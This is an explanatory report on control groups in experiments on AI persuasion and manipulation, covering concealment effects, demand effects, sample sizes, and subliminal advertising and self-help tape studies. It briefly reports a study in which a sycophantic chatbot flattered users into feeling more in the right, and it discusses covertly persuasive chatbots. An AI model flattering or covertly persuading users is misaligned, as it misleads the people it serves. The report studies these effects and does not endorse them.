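# Control conditions in experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

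## What a comparison group allows an experiment to claim

Experiments on AI persuasion measure whether text or conversation from an AI system changes people's opinions or choices. In a typical study, several hundred or several thousand people take an online survey about, say, a tax policy. Some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for the policy, and everyone rates the policy from 0 to 100. Experiments on manipulation add an element such as a hidden purpose or a misleading claim and test whether it makes the message more persuasive. Both kinds of experiment also need a control condition, in which people get something else or nothing.

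The choice of control condition determines what a result means. The issue predates chatbots. Subliminal advertising flashes words too fast for viewers to notice, and if a hidden message influences people, the effect may come entirely from its content rather than from its being hidden.

### Why an effect is always a difference

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about a tax policy and then rates the policy at 70. That rating alone doesn't show what effect the chatbot had, because nobody can observe the rating she would have given without it. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to two conditions and compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody measured. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. The difference between the groups' average ratings then estimates the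 average effect of one condition relative to the other.

This holds only under certain assumptions, which Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) call relatively weak in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. Random assignment has to work, one person's answer must not depend on which condition other people got, and people must not drop out of one group more than the other. Dropout is a particular concern in chatbot experiments. A ten-minute argument will drive off some impatient or hostile participants, and if the control group has nothing to sit through, the people left in the two groups are no longer comparable.

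An experiment measures an effect as the difference between two conditions, so its claim about the effect holds only relative to the comparison group. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, notes that the same drug can look beneficial compared with a placebo but useless compared with the existing treatment. He also discusses an experiment in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. Half the participants talked to a sycophantic AI about a real quarrel from their lives, and half talked to a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI came away more convinced that they were in the right. But in one version, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic AI to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because the critical AI made people less convinced that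 they were right. Separating its effect from that of the sycophantic AI would require a third group that talked to neither.

### Baselines, active controls and matched comparisons

The simplest comparison group is a *no-message baseline*, which consists of people who receive no persuasive message on the topic. They might just answer the survey. An *active control* group can also serve as a baseline because it receives no such message, but its members do an activity similar to the treatment group's, such as chatting with an AI about an unrelated subject. Subtracting their answers from the treatment group's removes the effects of the activity alone, such as ten minutes of attention or the novelty of talking to a machine.

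The best-known active control is the placebo pill used in drug trials. A placebo effect is a change that comes from expecting a treatment to work rather than from its active ingredient. Patients in a drug trial cannot tell the real pill from the inert one, so both groups should expect to improve equally, according to a release from the University of Illinois News Bureau. Psychologists can rarely disguise a treatment this way. People who use a brain-training program for ten hours know what kind of training it was, and the release adds that a control group that does crosswords for ten hours probably won't expect the same improvement on the same tasks.

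*The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot et al., 2013) argues that researchers can credit a treatment itself only when both groups have the same expectation of improvement. Few scientists would accept a comparison between anxious patients in a new therapy and anxious patients with no treatment, since only the treated ones expect to get better. An active control improves on that but does not guarantee equal expectations. The point applies to persuasion with some adjustment. Someone who has just argued with a chatbot about immigration may well expect their view of immigration to have shifted, while someone who has just chatted about gardening has no such expectation. Using the gardening chat as a control therefore removes the effect of chatting but not the effect of expecting to change.

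Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published studies and found that survey researchers used placebo texts inconsistently. They proposed averaging over many placebos when researchers don't know exactly which side effects of taking part the placebo should cancel. To show that this was practical, they generated 5,000 placebo texts with GPT-2, an early language model, and ran two experiments with 2,975 people. Averaging protects a study against one odd placebo, such as a gardening text that happens to put readers in a generous mood. But it doesn't control for expectations if none of the texts gives readers a reason to expect to change their minds.

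A *matched comparison*, in which two conditions differ only in the feature whose effect the researchers want to claim, is stricter than any of these. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came close to one in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs giving their political opinions, then had an AI model write a second paragraph for each opinion, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on 100-point scales. Because each writer contributed both kinds of paragraph, the gap cannot come from confident people being more inclined to use AI.

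In the same study, the difference shrank as the match got tighter. When the AI model received only the writer's numerical rating of the proposal and had to invent the reasons, reader perceptions shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales. When it received the writer's full paragraph to rewrite, the average shift was 4.8 points, less than half as large. Holding more of the content constant commonly shrinks the difference in this way, so matched comparisons need more participants to detect it.

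For questions about hidden persuasion, the relevant comparison is between two versions of the same message. In the *covert version*, people do not notice the message or do not know that it is meant to persuade. In the *overt version*, they know that the message is there or that it is meant to persuade.

### Total effect and concealment effect

Two subtractions follow from these definitions:

Total effect = average outcome with the message − average outcome under the no-message baseline

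Concealment effect = average outcome under the covert version − average outcome under the overt version

Take an invented experiment in which researchers measure support for a policy from 0 to 100, and treat the averages as exact for now.

| Condition | Average support | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| No-message baseline | 50 | |
| Overt version | 60 | +10 |
| Covert version | 58 | +8 |

The covert message has a total effect of +8 (58 − 50) and a concealment effect of −2 (58 − 60). So the message persuades people, but hiding it does not increase its effect, since people who saw it openly moved slightly further.

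Now delete the middle row. A team that ran only the covert version and the baseline would still find +8, and might well announce that covert persuasion works. In one sense it does. But the total effect of a covert message is a sum:

Total effect of covert version = total effect of overt version + concealment effect

In this example, the 8-point effect combines a 10-point gain from the message itself with a 2-point loss from concealment. A team that knows only the total cannot work out either part. If the overt version had left people at the baseline of 50, the whole effect would have come from concealment. If it had taken them to 70, concealment would have reduced the effect by 12 points. The total would be 8 in either case, so a no-message baseline cannot show that a method of delivery has special power. A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the total more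 precise.

Without a baseline, a team would find that the covert message scored 2 points lower than the overt one, but could not tell whether both messages worked or both failed. If the baseline had been 60 instead of 50, the overt message would have had no effect and the covert one would have backfired slightly.

### Three claims that people run together

Abstracts and headlines about AI persuasion tend to mix up three claims: that a message works, that one way of delivering it works better than another, and that it would change real-world outcomes.

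Researchers need a no-message baseline to claim that a message works, and preferably an active control, so that they don't count the effect of chatting for ten minutes as persuasion. Most of the large effects reported in this field come from comparisons of this kind, which are good evidence that people who hear an argument move towards it.

To claim that the way arguments are delivered affects persuasion, an experiment needs a comparison group that differs only in delivery. For example, to show that hiding a chatbot's purpose makes it more persuasive, the comparison group has to hear the same arguments from the same chatbot with its purpose disclosed. To show that conversation itself makes arguments more persuasive, the comparison group needs the same arguments without the conversation. Any other difference in what the groups receive, such as the length, accuracy or number of arguments, could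 also explain the result.

A claim about outcomes in the world requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have encountered, which may be an advertisement or a friend rather than silence. It also has to account for how many people the message would reach. If 5% of voters would sit through a political conversation with a chatbot, a total effect of 8 points among them comes to 0.4 points across the electorate. The outcome has to be one that matters, such as a vote or a purchase, measured some time after the message. Experiments outside the survey setting can come closer to meeting these requirements. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon tested a design of this sort, including a placebo control, in a study of door-to-door canvassing. In canvassing research, a placebo usually means that the canvasser knocks and talks about something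 unrelated, so researchers can compare the people who open the door in each group.

For some questions about harm, the baseline is the right comparison, rather than the matched one. Suppose a company secretly showed its users the covert message from the table, and that these users would otherwise have seen nothing on the subject. If the policy is bad for them, the harm is the 8-point shift. An open message would have moved them by 10 points, but that is no defence, because nobody was going to show them one.

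Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act contains a test of this form. It prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The word "otherwise" implies a comparison, but as Tappin points out, neither the Act nor its guidelines appear to specify which one: no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, or some other source of information. A regulator who compares the AI's message with no message will find manipulation in some cases where a regulator who compares it with an overt version will not.

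### Answers that change to please the researcher

Participants sometimes guess what the researchers expect and change their answers to match, which is called a *demand effect*. Unlike a placebo effect, in which the expectation really changes the person, a demand effect can change someone's rating without changing their opinion. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) also distinguishes demand effects from the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is observing them, and from social desirability bias, a tendency to give respectable answers whatever the researchers want.

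Researchers disagree somewhat about how large demand effects are. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some participants about the study's purpose beforehand, in some cases including the hypothesis itself. On average, this made no detectable difference to the results. Offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis changed the results in some of the experiments, but again not on average. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Where doubt remains, they recommend bounding. In the usual version, researchers hint to some participants that they want higher answers and to others that they want lower ones. They then treat the difference between the two groups' answers as a limit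 on how much participants' unprompted guesses about the study's purpose could affect the results.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. The cues shifted answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A new result would probably fall between 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis and 0.46 away from it, so some participants apparently resist the cues.

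These findings are compatible if demand effects are usually small but occasionally larger. How much they matter then depends on the size of the effect that a study claims. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, which is realistic for a 100-point opinion question, 0.21 standard deviations is about 5 points. A demand effect of that size would account for only half of the overt message's 10-point total effect, but it could mask or reverse a 2-point concealment effect.

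The covert–overt comparison is also unusually vulnerable to demand effects. In most experiments both groups know equally little about the purpose, so much of the demand cancels out when the groups are compared. Here the overt group learns about the persuasive purpose by design. Obliging participants in that group will report more change than they feel and contrary ones will report less, and either response distorts the estimated effect of concealment. The reassuring survey evidence comes from short written treatments and may not carry over to chatbots. Mummolo and Peterson argue that online surveys are safe partly because no experimenter is present to give off cues, and a chatbot that talks with the participant for ten minutes is closer to an experimenter than a page of text is.

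### Why matched comparisons need so many people

Two versions of the same message share most of their content, so most of their effect cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. What remains is usually small, and small differences take large samples to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave a rule that is easy to remember:

n per group ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

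The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the difference is the true gap that the researchers want to be able to detect. The 16 follows from two conventions. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, meaning that if there were no true difference, a false alarm in either direction would occur 5% of the time. The study also has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard error of the gap between two group averages, roughly its typical chance error, is √(2 × variance / n), where n is the number of participants in each group. The observed gap must reach about 2 standard errors to count as significant, and the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger to give the study 80% power. Setting the difference equal to 2.84 standard errors and solving for n gives n ≈ 16 × variance / difference².

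With a standard deviation of 25, the variance is 625. Detecting a 10-point difference takes 16 × 625 / 100 = 100 people per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 16 × 625 / 4 = 2,500. Because the difference is squared, an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. Researchers who want 90% power replace the 16 with 21, which raises the 2-point comparison to about 3,300 per group. Lehr offers the rule only as a rough approximation.

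So a team that plans around the total effect in the table (8 points, about 160 people per group) has almost no chance of detecting the concealment effect with the same groups. There is little reason to leave the baseline out of a large matched comparison, since adding one requires few extra people. A team that already has 2,500 people in each of the covert and overt groups can detect the covert message's 8-point total effect by adding a baseline of about 80 people, because nearly all the chance error then comes from the small group.

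Researchers need fewer participants if they ask for people's opinions before the message as well as after it. People's starting opinions vary widely, and a prior rating lets researchers remove much of that variation. If the before and after ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the original, and the 2-point comparison needs 900 people per group instead of 2,500. The control group is still necessary because opinions can drift between the two questions for other reasons, such as the news or people thinking harder the second time.

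Researchers used to worry that asking twice would change people's answers, by revealing the topic or making them want to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this across six studies and found much the same results with and without the earlier question. Jordan and colleagues then ran six experiments on three samples, 13,163 people in all. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the estimated effect was smaller when people had answered beforehand, though many of the individual differences were within chance. They still recommend the design for most purposes, and the invented example supports that advice. If asking twice shrank the 2-point difference by a fifth, to 1.6 points, the study would need about 1,400 people per group, still far fewer than 2,500.

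### When no significant difference means no difference

Small matched comparisons often produce non-significant results, which write-ups then wrongly interpret as showing that concealment made no difference. Suppose a team tests the covert and overt versions on 100 people each and observes the true gap of −2 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about −9 to +5. The result is not significant, but it is also compatible with the covert version being 5 points stronger than the overt one, which would be a serious finding.

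To support a claim of no meaningful difference, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They set a limit in advance, say 5 points in either direction, and test whether the data rule out a larger difference. A study usually passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from about −7.8 to +3.8 and the study fails, while with 2,500 per group it runs from −3.2 to −0.8 and the study passes. Because the second interval is also entirely below zero, the same data would show that hiding the message weakens it, but by less than 5 points.

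To plan for this, researchers choose a sample size that lets the study statistically reject certain effect sizes, which is how the textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* describes a power analysis. The limit should be the smallest difference anyone would care about, and researchers have to commit to it before they see the data. With a limit of 10 points, even the study with 100 people per group would have passed.

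## Subliminal advertising: hidden words, neutral words and open messages

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told reporters in New York that he had raised sales at a cinema by flashing slogans too briefly for anyone to read. According to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, he claimed that "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" had appeared for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Popcorn sales supposedly rose by 57.7% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%, although the BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* reverses the figures.

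First Things' *Eat Popcorn* notes that Vicary did not disclose how he had controlled the experiment or where he had run it, so it is unclear what he measured the rise in sales against. If he compared sales during the flashes with sales in earlier weeks, hot weather or a hungrier crowd could have produced the increase. Choosing at random which screenings carried the slogans would have dealt with that problem, but it would have measured only the total effect of flashing them. To show that hiding the slogans helped, Vicary would also have needed some screenings that displayed "eat popcorn" for long enough to read.

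Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?* reports that the president of the Psychological Corporation, a testing company, challenged Vicary to repeat the experiment, and that sales did not rise when he did. The article says Vicary then admitted making up the results, but Discover quotes a 1962 interview in which he conceded only that his data were "too small to be meaningful".

### A hidden brand name against hidden nonsense

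Later researchers showed the control group a hidden stimulus too. *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, by Brannon and Brock, describes a 1970 experiment by Hawkins in which participants thought they were helping to measure how quickly people recognise car brands. Alongside the car names, Hawkins flashed the word COKE to one group for 2.7 milliseconds at a time, 40 times over about 15 minutes. He flashed a meaningless string, such as NYTP, to a control group on the same schedule. The COKE group then rated themselves thirstier than the control group did.

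Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, applied the same kind of control to a choice between brands. *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues, 2009), which built on that study, describes its procedure. While participants did a visual detection task, a string of letters flashed up 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time. For one group the string was "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea. For the other it was "Npeic Tol", which uses all but one of the brand name's letters. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a mineral water, and said how much they intended to drink each brand and how thirsty they were.

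Thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice in the group that got the brand name, but not in the nonsense group. Since thirsty people may differ from others in many ways, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave half the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty. The hidden brand name again increased choices of Lipton Ice, but only among the thirsty.

"Npeic Tol" is a very good control for one purpose. Both groups did the same task and received the same number of flashes of the same length, made up of nearly the same letters, so the only thing left to explain a difference is that one string named a drink. The nonsense string also equalises the two groups' expectations. If nobody can see the flashes, nobody knows which group they are in, and nobody can oblige the researchers by picking the right drink. (Commercial self-help recordings lose this advantage,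 because the label tells buyers what to expect.)

The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the hidden word's content. It cannot show whether hiding the word made it more effective, because both groups' strings were hidden. Thirsty people might have chosen Lipton Ice even more often after reading the name in plain sight. The role of thirst doesn't show that hiding the word helped either, since an open advertisement for a drink probably also works better on thirsty people.

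Filling the gap takes at least one more group, which sees "Lipton Ice" for long enough to read it. Preferably it takes two. Having the string "Npeic Tol" pop up legibly 25 times might puzzle or irritate people enough to change their answers, so a careful team would subtract that from the effect of the visible brand name, just as it subtracts the hidden nonsense from the hidden brand name. The concealment effect is then a difference between two differences:

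Concealment effect = (hidden brand − hidden nonsense) − (visible brand − visible nonsense)

This design needs a large sample. When about half of people choose each drink, the variance of a single choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By Lehr's rule, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 400 people in each. The full design subtracts the gap between two more groups, which doubles the variance of the estimate, so it needs 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in total. The experiments on drinks and brands in this literature typically have between 60 and 250 participants.

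### Replications and the size of the effect

Brannon and Brock compared the history of subliminal persuasion to a play in three acts: someone observes an effect in the field, someone reproduces it in a laboratory, and then others fail to reproduce it. Bermeitinger and colleagues hoped to succeed where others had failed. They had 64 people, mostly students, play a computer game in which a figure jumped for banknotes. During the game, they flashed one of two invented logos for dextrose pills, for 10 milliseconds at a time, along with the German word for "concentration". In the breaks, players could take pills from two bowls, each labelled with one of the logos.

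The more tired players were, the more they favoured the bowl whose logo had flashed during their game. The correlation was 0.34, so tiredness accounted for about 12% of the variation in that preference. The study measured what players actually consumed instead of a hypothetical choice, and each logo was the hidden one for half the players, which rules out one logo being more attractive as the explanation. But every player was shown a hidden logo, so, as Bermeitinger and colleagues acknowledge, they couldn't tell whether the flashes increased pill-taking overall. They also didn't assign people to be tired, so some other difference between tired players and the rest may have affected the result.

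Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, tested hidden brand names in conditions closer to real shopping. A hidden brand name raised thirsty people's intention to buy an underdog brand over the market leader, and in a second study it also affected what thirsty people chose in a simulated store. A third study followed the same plan but put 15 minutes between the flashes and the choice, and found no significant effect. An advertiser would usually need the effect to last that long. But no study randomly assigned people to different delays, and a significant result in one study followed by a non-significant result in another does not establish that the two differ. No group saw the brand name openly, so the studies also cannot show whether the effect of hidden messages fades faster than that of ordinary ones.

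A more recent attempt at replication failed. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a conference poster by Huestegge, reports an experiment with 230 people that varied thirst and compared a well-known drink's name with a non-word. Some of the results looked promising, so a second experiment, with 146 people, used only the condition that should have worked best, with participants as thirsty as possible. It found no effect on choice. Huestegge concludes that the data do not support subliminal brand priming.

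That conclusion fairly reports what the data support, but the second experiment could not have ruled out a modest effect. If the 146 people were split evenly and both groups had chosen the drink at the same rate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still have run from about −16 to +16 percentage points.

The likely effect is much smaller than that. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined the earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.0585 between subliminal advertising and choice. When people are evenly divided between two groups and two products, that correlation means a difference of about 6 percentage points, such as 53% against 47%. Trappey concluded that subliminal advertising is ineffective, but noted that the correlation is larger than the one for aspirin's effect on heart attacks. That comparison rather weakens the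 conclusion, because doctors have prescribed aspirin on the basis of its smaller correlation. Six extra points would be valuable to most advertisers if the effect were real and lasted until people reached the shop.

Reliably detecting a true effect of 6 points would take about 1,170 people per group. With samples of 60 to 250, most studies will miss an effect of that size, and those that find one will overestimate it, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance in a small sample. If journals are more likely to publish positive results, this is enough to produce all three stages of this history, even if nobody made a mistake. The meta-analysis also predates the finding that thirst matters, so its small average could mask a larger effect among motivated people. It estimates the total effect of hidden messages and doesn't isolate the effect of hiding them.

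### How researchers check that nobody noticed

All of this assumes that participants did not notice the hidden words. Suppose that 30% of participants notice a flashed brand name and that it raises choices of the brand by 20 percentage points among them, but has no effect on everyone else. The covert group will then show an overall effect of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, the size that Trappey found, without any subliminal influence.

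Such a leak also distorts the comparison with an overt version. If 30% of the covert group actually received the overt version, the measured difference between the groups is only 70% of the true effect of concealment. A sloppy check therefore leads researchers to overestimate how well hidden messages work and underestimate how much hiding them matters.

Researchers define "unnoticed" in two ways. Below the *subjective threshold*, people say they saw nothing. Below the *objective threshold*, they do no better than chance when they have to guess, for example, which of two words just flashed. The objective threshold is stricter, because people who say they saw nothing can often still guess better than chance.

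Karremans and colleagues checked whether people could see the flashed word by asking a separate group to report it. Bermeitinger and colleagues object that this task is hard, and that people can fail it even when they have seen something, such as a couple of letters or a shape. They add that the 23-millisecond flash was rather long, since some participants in other experiments could detect words shown for 17 milliseconds. In their own check, the same people who had played the game watched 50 more flashes afterward and picked which of the two logos had appeared each time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.47.

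That average did not differ significantly from guessing. This alone would be weak evidence that the players saw little, but the confidence interval, about 0.43 to 0.51, is narrow enough to rule out the players as a group having seen much. Three of the 61 players in the analysis scored differently from chance at the 5% level, about as many as expected by luck alone. Leaving out the players with suspicious scores did not change the findings. These checks make the pill study better evidence than the iced-tea study that a hidden brand can have an effect.

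A message can also be hidden so well that viewers don't register it even unconsciously, and then researchers can't learn anything about subliminal persuasion from a null result. Brannon and Brock compare the problem to testing whether vodka makes someone worse at a video game while keeping them convinced they are drinking plain tonic. A dose too small to taste may also be too small to have an effect.

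For this reason, researchers like to pair a *direct measure*, which tests whether people can perceive the word when they try, with an *indirect measure*, which tests whether the word affects a response they weren't asked to base on it. The ideal finding is an indirect effect in people who score at chance on the direct measure. Researchers traditionally looked for this by making the word so faint that everyone scored at chance, but that approach requires them to prove the absence of a direct effect.

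Greenwald, Klinger and Schuh (1995), in *Activation by Marginally Perceptible ("Subliminal") Stimuli*, found a way round this. In 20 experiments with 2,026 students, they showed a four-letter word to one eye while showing the other eye a pattern that hid the word from most people. In the main task, students pressed a left or right key to show which side of the centre the word was on. Their accuracy with ordinary words was the direct measure. On other trials the word was LEFT or RIGH (RIGHT cut to four letters), and the indirect measure was whether the word's meaning made students more likely to press the matching key, wherever the word appeared.

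Greenwald and colleagues made the words easier to see for some students than for others. They plotted each student's indirect score against their direct score and fitted a straight line. The line's height where the direct score is zero estimates the word's influence on someone who cannot see it. Researchers can use a standard significance test to check whether that height is above zero, without having to prove that any student couldn't see the word. Across 17 experiments and 1,431 students, the height was above zero (p = 0.0016).

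The influence was tiny. In one large subset of the experiments, the line's height was 0.039, meaning students pressed the right key roughly 1.6 percentage points more often after RIGH than after LEFT. In a second task, students judged whether a visible word was pleasant while a hidden pleasant or unpleasant word accompanied it, and the line's height was not significantly above zero. This second result is discouraging for advertisers, who want hidden words to change how people evaluate things.

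The method can also produce a false positive, because noise in the direct measure flattens the fitted line and so raises its value at a direct score of zero. If the true line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.1, the average direct score is 0.6, and half the variation in direct scores is noise, the fitted line will have a value of 0.03 at that point. Greenwald and colleagues found 0.039, which is not much higher. Their result is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that people can extract a word's meaning without being able to see the word. It also concerns key presses made within a second or so, which are very different from buying a drink.

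### Warning people about words they cannot see

Experiments that flash a persuasive message to some people and show the same message openly to others are rare. Neither Karremans and colleagues nor Bermeitinger and colleagues included an open version. The closest experiment in research on subliminal advertising kept the brand name invisible throughout but told some participants that it was there.

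Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues (2013), in *Warning: You Are Being Primed!*, found that warning people about subliminal messages weakened the effect of hidden brand names. Jarrett (2013), in *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages*, describes the first study, which had 173 students. Some had "7-up" or "Nestea" flashed at them for 17 milliseconds, while a control group saw no brand. Half of those shown a brand name were warned beforehand that a subliminal message was coming and that such messages can affect behaviour. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between the two drinks. Thirsty students tended to choose the brand that had flashed, unless they had been warned.

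In the second study, a warning given after the flashes worked just as well as one given before them, so it cannot have worked by changing how people perceived the brand name. Verwijmeren and colleagues suggest that warned people become more cautious about acting on whatever comes to mind first. The warning still worked when people had to remember a long number at the same time, so this caution apparently takes little mental effort.

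In this report's terms, the unwarned students received a covert version and the warned students something close to an overt one, and the covert version worked better. This is the best evidence in the subliminal literature that concealment adds to persuasion. The warned students couldn't have deliberately avoided the flashed brand, because they couldn't see which one it was. The link between the warning and the choice was obvious, as the researchers acknowledged, so these students may have wanted to show that they could resist, but that could at most have made their choices more random.

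The study, however, gives a very imprecise estimate of how much a warning matters, because its 173 students were split into three groups of fewer than 60 each and the effect appeared only among those who were thirsty. The warning was also unusually explicit. It told viewers that they were about to be influenced and that the attempt might work, which few advertisements do.

### Whether an open message is a fair comparison

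Defenders of subliminal research can reasonably object to requiring an overt version. When people can read a brand name, they may recognise an advertisement and resist it, or suspect that it has swayed them and correct for that. The overt and covert versions would then differ in more than visibility.

There is evidence that knowing about an attempt at influence matters separately from seeing the message, since Verwijmeren and colleagues changed people's choices without changing what anyone could see. In the experiments by Greenwald and colleagues, the researchers told students who could plainly see the pleasant and unpleasant words to ignore them. Students with hidden words got no such instruction, since most of them didn't know the words were there. The visible words had surprisingly little effect, and there is no way to tell how much of that was due to the instruction.

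It helps to separate the two things that an open advertisement reveals:

| | People don't suspect an attempt to influence them | People know about the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Message invisible** | Karremans and colleagues; unwarned students in Verwijmeren and colleagues | Warned students in Verwijmeren and colleagues |
| **Message visible** | A brand name that crops up in a word puzzle | An ordinary advertisement |

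A subliminal advertisement (top left of the table) differs from an ordinary one (bottom right) in two ways: whether people can read the words, and whether they have reason to be suspicious of them. Whether comparing the two is a flaw depends on the claim. Someone who claims that the mind processes unseen words in an especially powerful way should compare the two rows within the left-hand column, using a visible brand name that people have no reason to be suspicious of, so that resistance doesn't affect the result.

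Vicary's claim was different because he was selling a technique. Cinema owners needed to know whether hidden slogans would sell more popcorn than the advertisements they could already show. If hidden slogans work better because they get past people's resistance, an experiment that removed this advantage would remove part of the effect under study. The diagonal comparison is therefore the right one for his claim, even though it doesn't show why one kind of message works better than the other.

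The reply also assumes that openness can only make a message less persuasive. But an open message can be longer than two words and give reasons, and people can remember it and repeat it to others. Laboratory results on single words are mixed. When researchers have shown the same words masked and unmasked, the masked words have generally had weaker effects on how quickly and accurately people classify other words. But in some experiments on effort, masked emotional images or words had an effect that vanished or reversed when they were clearly visible. Resistance is a good reason to expect that an open message might do worse, but an experiment has to include one to find out. A chatbot's words are always visible, so experiments that disclose or hide its persuasive purpose stay in the bottom row of the table and can isolate the effect of knowing that purpose.

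## Subliminal self-help tapes: separating the message from the label

Buyers of subliminal self-help tapes know from the box what the hidden message is meant to be, whereas subliminal advertising, if it works at all, works on people who don't know its message. One such tape, *Building Self-Confidence*, cost $12.95 and sounded like surf and seagulls. According to its brochure, the surf masked hundreds of repetitions of sentences such as "I am a secure person". *Subliminal Self-Help*, a review by a committee of the US National Research Council published by the National Academies Press, cited estimates that about 2,000 companies and individuals in the US and Canada were making these products, and that Americans spent $50 million on the tapes in 1987.

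Makers advertised the tapes with letters from happy customers. One man wrote that he got a new job and tripled his salary shortly after receiving a tape called *Wealth and Prosperity*. The committee gave several reasons why people might report improvement even if the tape contained no message. Deciding to address a problem can help by itself, and some people improve after signing up for psychotherapy but before it starts. People are also reluctant to conclude that they wasted their money and weeks of listening. Probably most important, people who expect a change tend to notice one. To find out whether the hidden words added anything, researchers had to separate their effect from the label's.

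### Swapping the labels

Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, ran the same experiment three times, with 237 volunteers in total. They accepted only people who wanted the benefits the tapes offered. In the brand-name priming studies, hidden names seemed to affect only thirsty people, so a tape maker could easily have dismissed a null result from people who didn't want to change. For one experiment, the researchers recruited through local newspaper advertisements, which probably attracted people much like the tapes' real customers.

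The volunteers first took tests of memory and self-esteem. Each then took home a commercial tape designed to improve one or the other, listened to it every day for about a month, and took the tests again. The researchers chose the labels at random, so about half the volunteers had a memory tape labelled as a self-esteem tape or the reverse. The experiment was double-blind, meaning neither the volunteers nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tape was which. The consent form didn't mention mislabelling, since people who knew the label might be wrong would have expected less from the tape.

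The table shows the design for one outcome, self-esteem. Each letter stands for a group's average rise in self-esteem over the month.

| Actual hidden content | Label says "self-esteem" | Label says "memory" |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-esteem** | A | B |
| **Memory** | C | D |

Two subtractions separate the message from the label:

Effect of hidden content = (A + B)/2 − (C + D)/2

Effect of label = (A + C)/2 − (B + D)/2

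The first comparison is between the rows. Each row has equal numbers of people with each label, so the effect of their expectations cancels out and only the hidden words differ. The second comparison is between the columns, which differ only in what people expected, because the hidden words are balanced in the same way. Any rise shared by all four groups cancels out in both comparisons.

A tape company hears only from customers in group A, who got the message and the label together. Suppose everyone's self-esteem score rises by 3 points over the month for unrelated reasons, the right label adds 2 points, and the hidden words add nothing. Groups A and C then gain 5 points, and groups B and D gain 3. The gain in group A is real, but customers can't tell from their own experience that the hidden words contributed nothing to it. The subtractions give 0 for content and 2 for the label.

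The same 237 volunteers also provide a test of the memory tapes, with the groups' roles reversed. Someone in group C, for example, has a memory tape labeled as a self-esteem tape. That tape is a placebo in the self-esteem test and a real but mislabeled treatment in the memory test.

The design can also test whether hidden words work only on people who believe in them, as a defender of the tapes could argue. The test compares A with C, because both groups expected more self-esteem but only group A got the words for it. This comparison uses only half the volunteers, so it is less precise.

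The design would miss a benefit that both kinds of tape shared. A memory tape contained sentences such as "My ability to remember and recall is increasing daily", which might also raise someone's self-esteem. If both kinds of tape helped with both outcomes, all four groups would improve and the content effect would still be zero. Ruling this out requires a tape with no hidden message.

### What people believed and what the tests showed

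*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* found that neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect after a month. Memory and self-esteem scores both rose overall, regardless of the tape's content or label. More than a third of the volunteers still believed that they had improved specifically in what the label promised.

In one of the experiments, described by the National Research Council committee, people listened to the tapes for five weeks. About half of those with a self-esteem label said that their self-esteem had risen, whether the tape was really for self-esteem or for memory. About half of those with a memory label likewise said that their memory had improved. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says*, a 1990 article on this experiment, reports that it had 78 volunteers and that the tapes had no effect on any of 14 tests,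 but that people given "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely to say that their self-esteem had improved as people given "memory" tapes.

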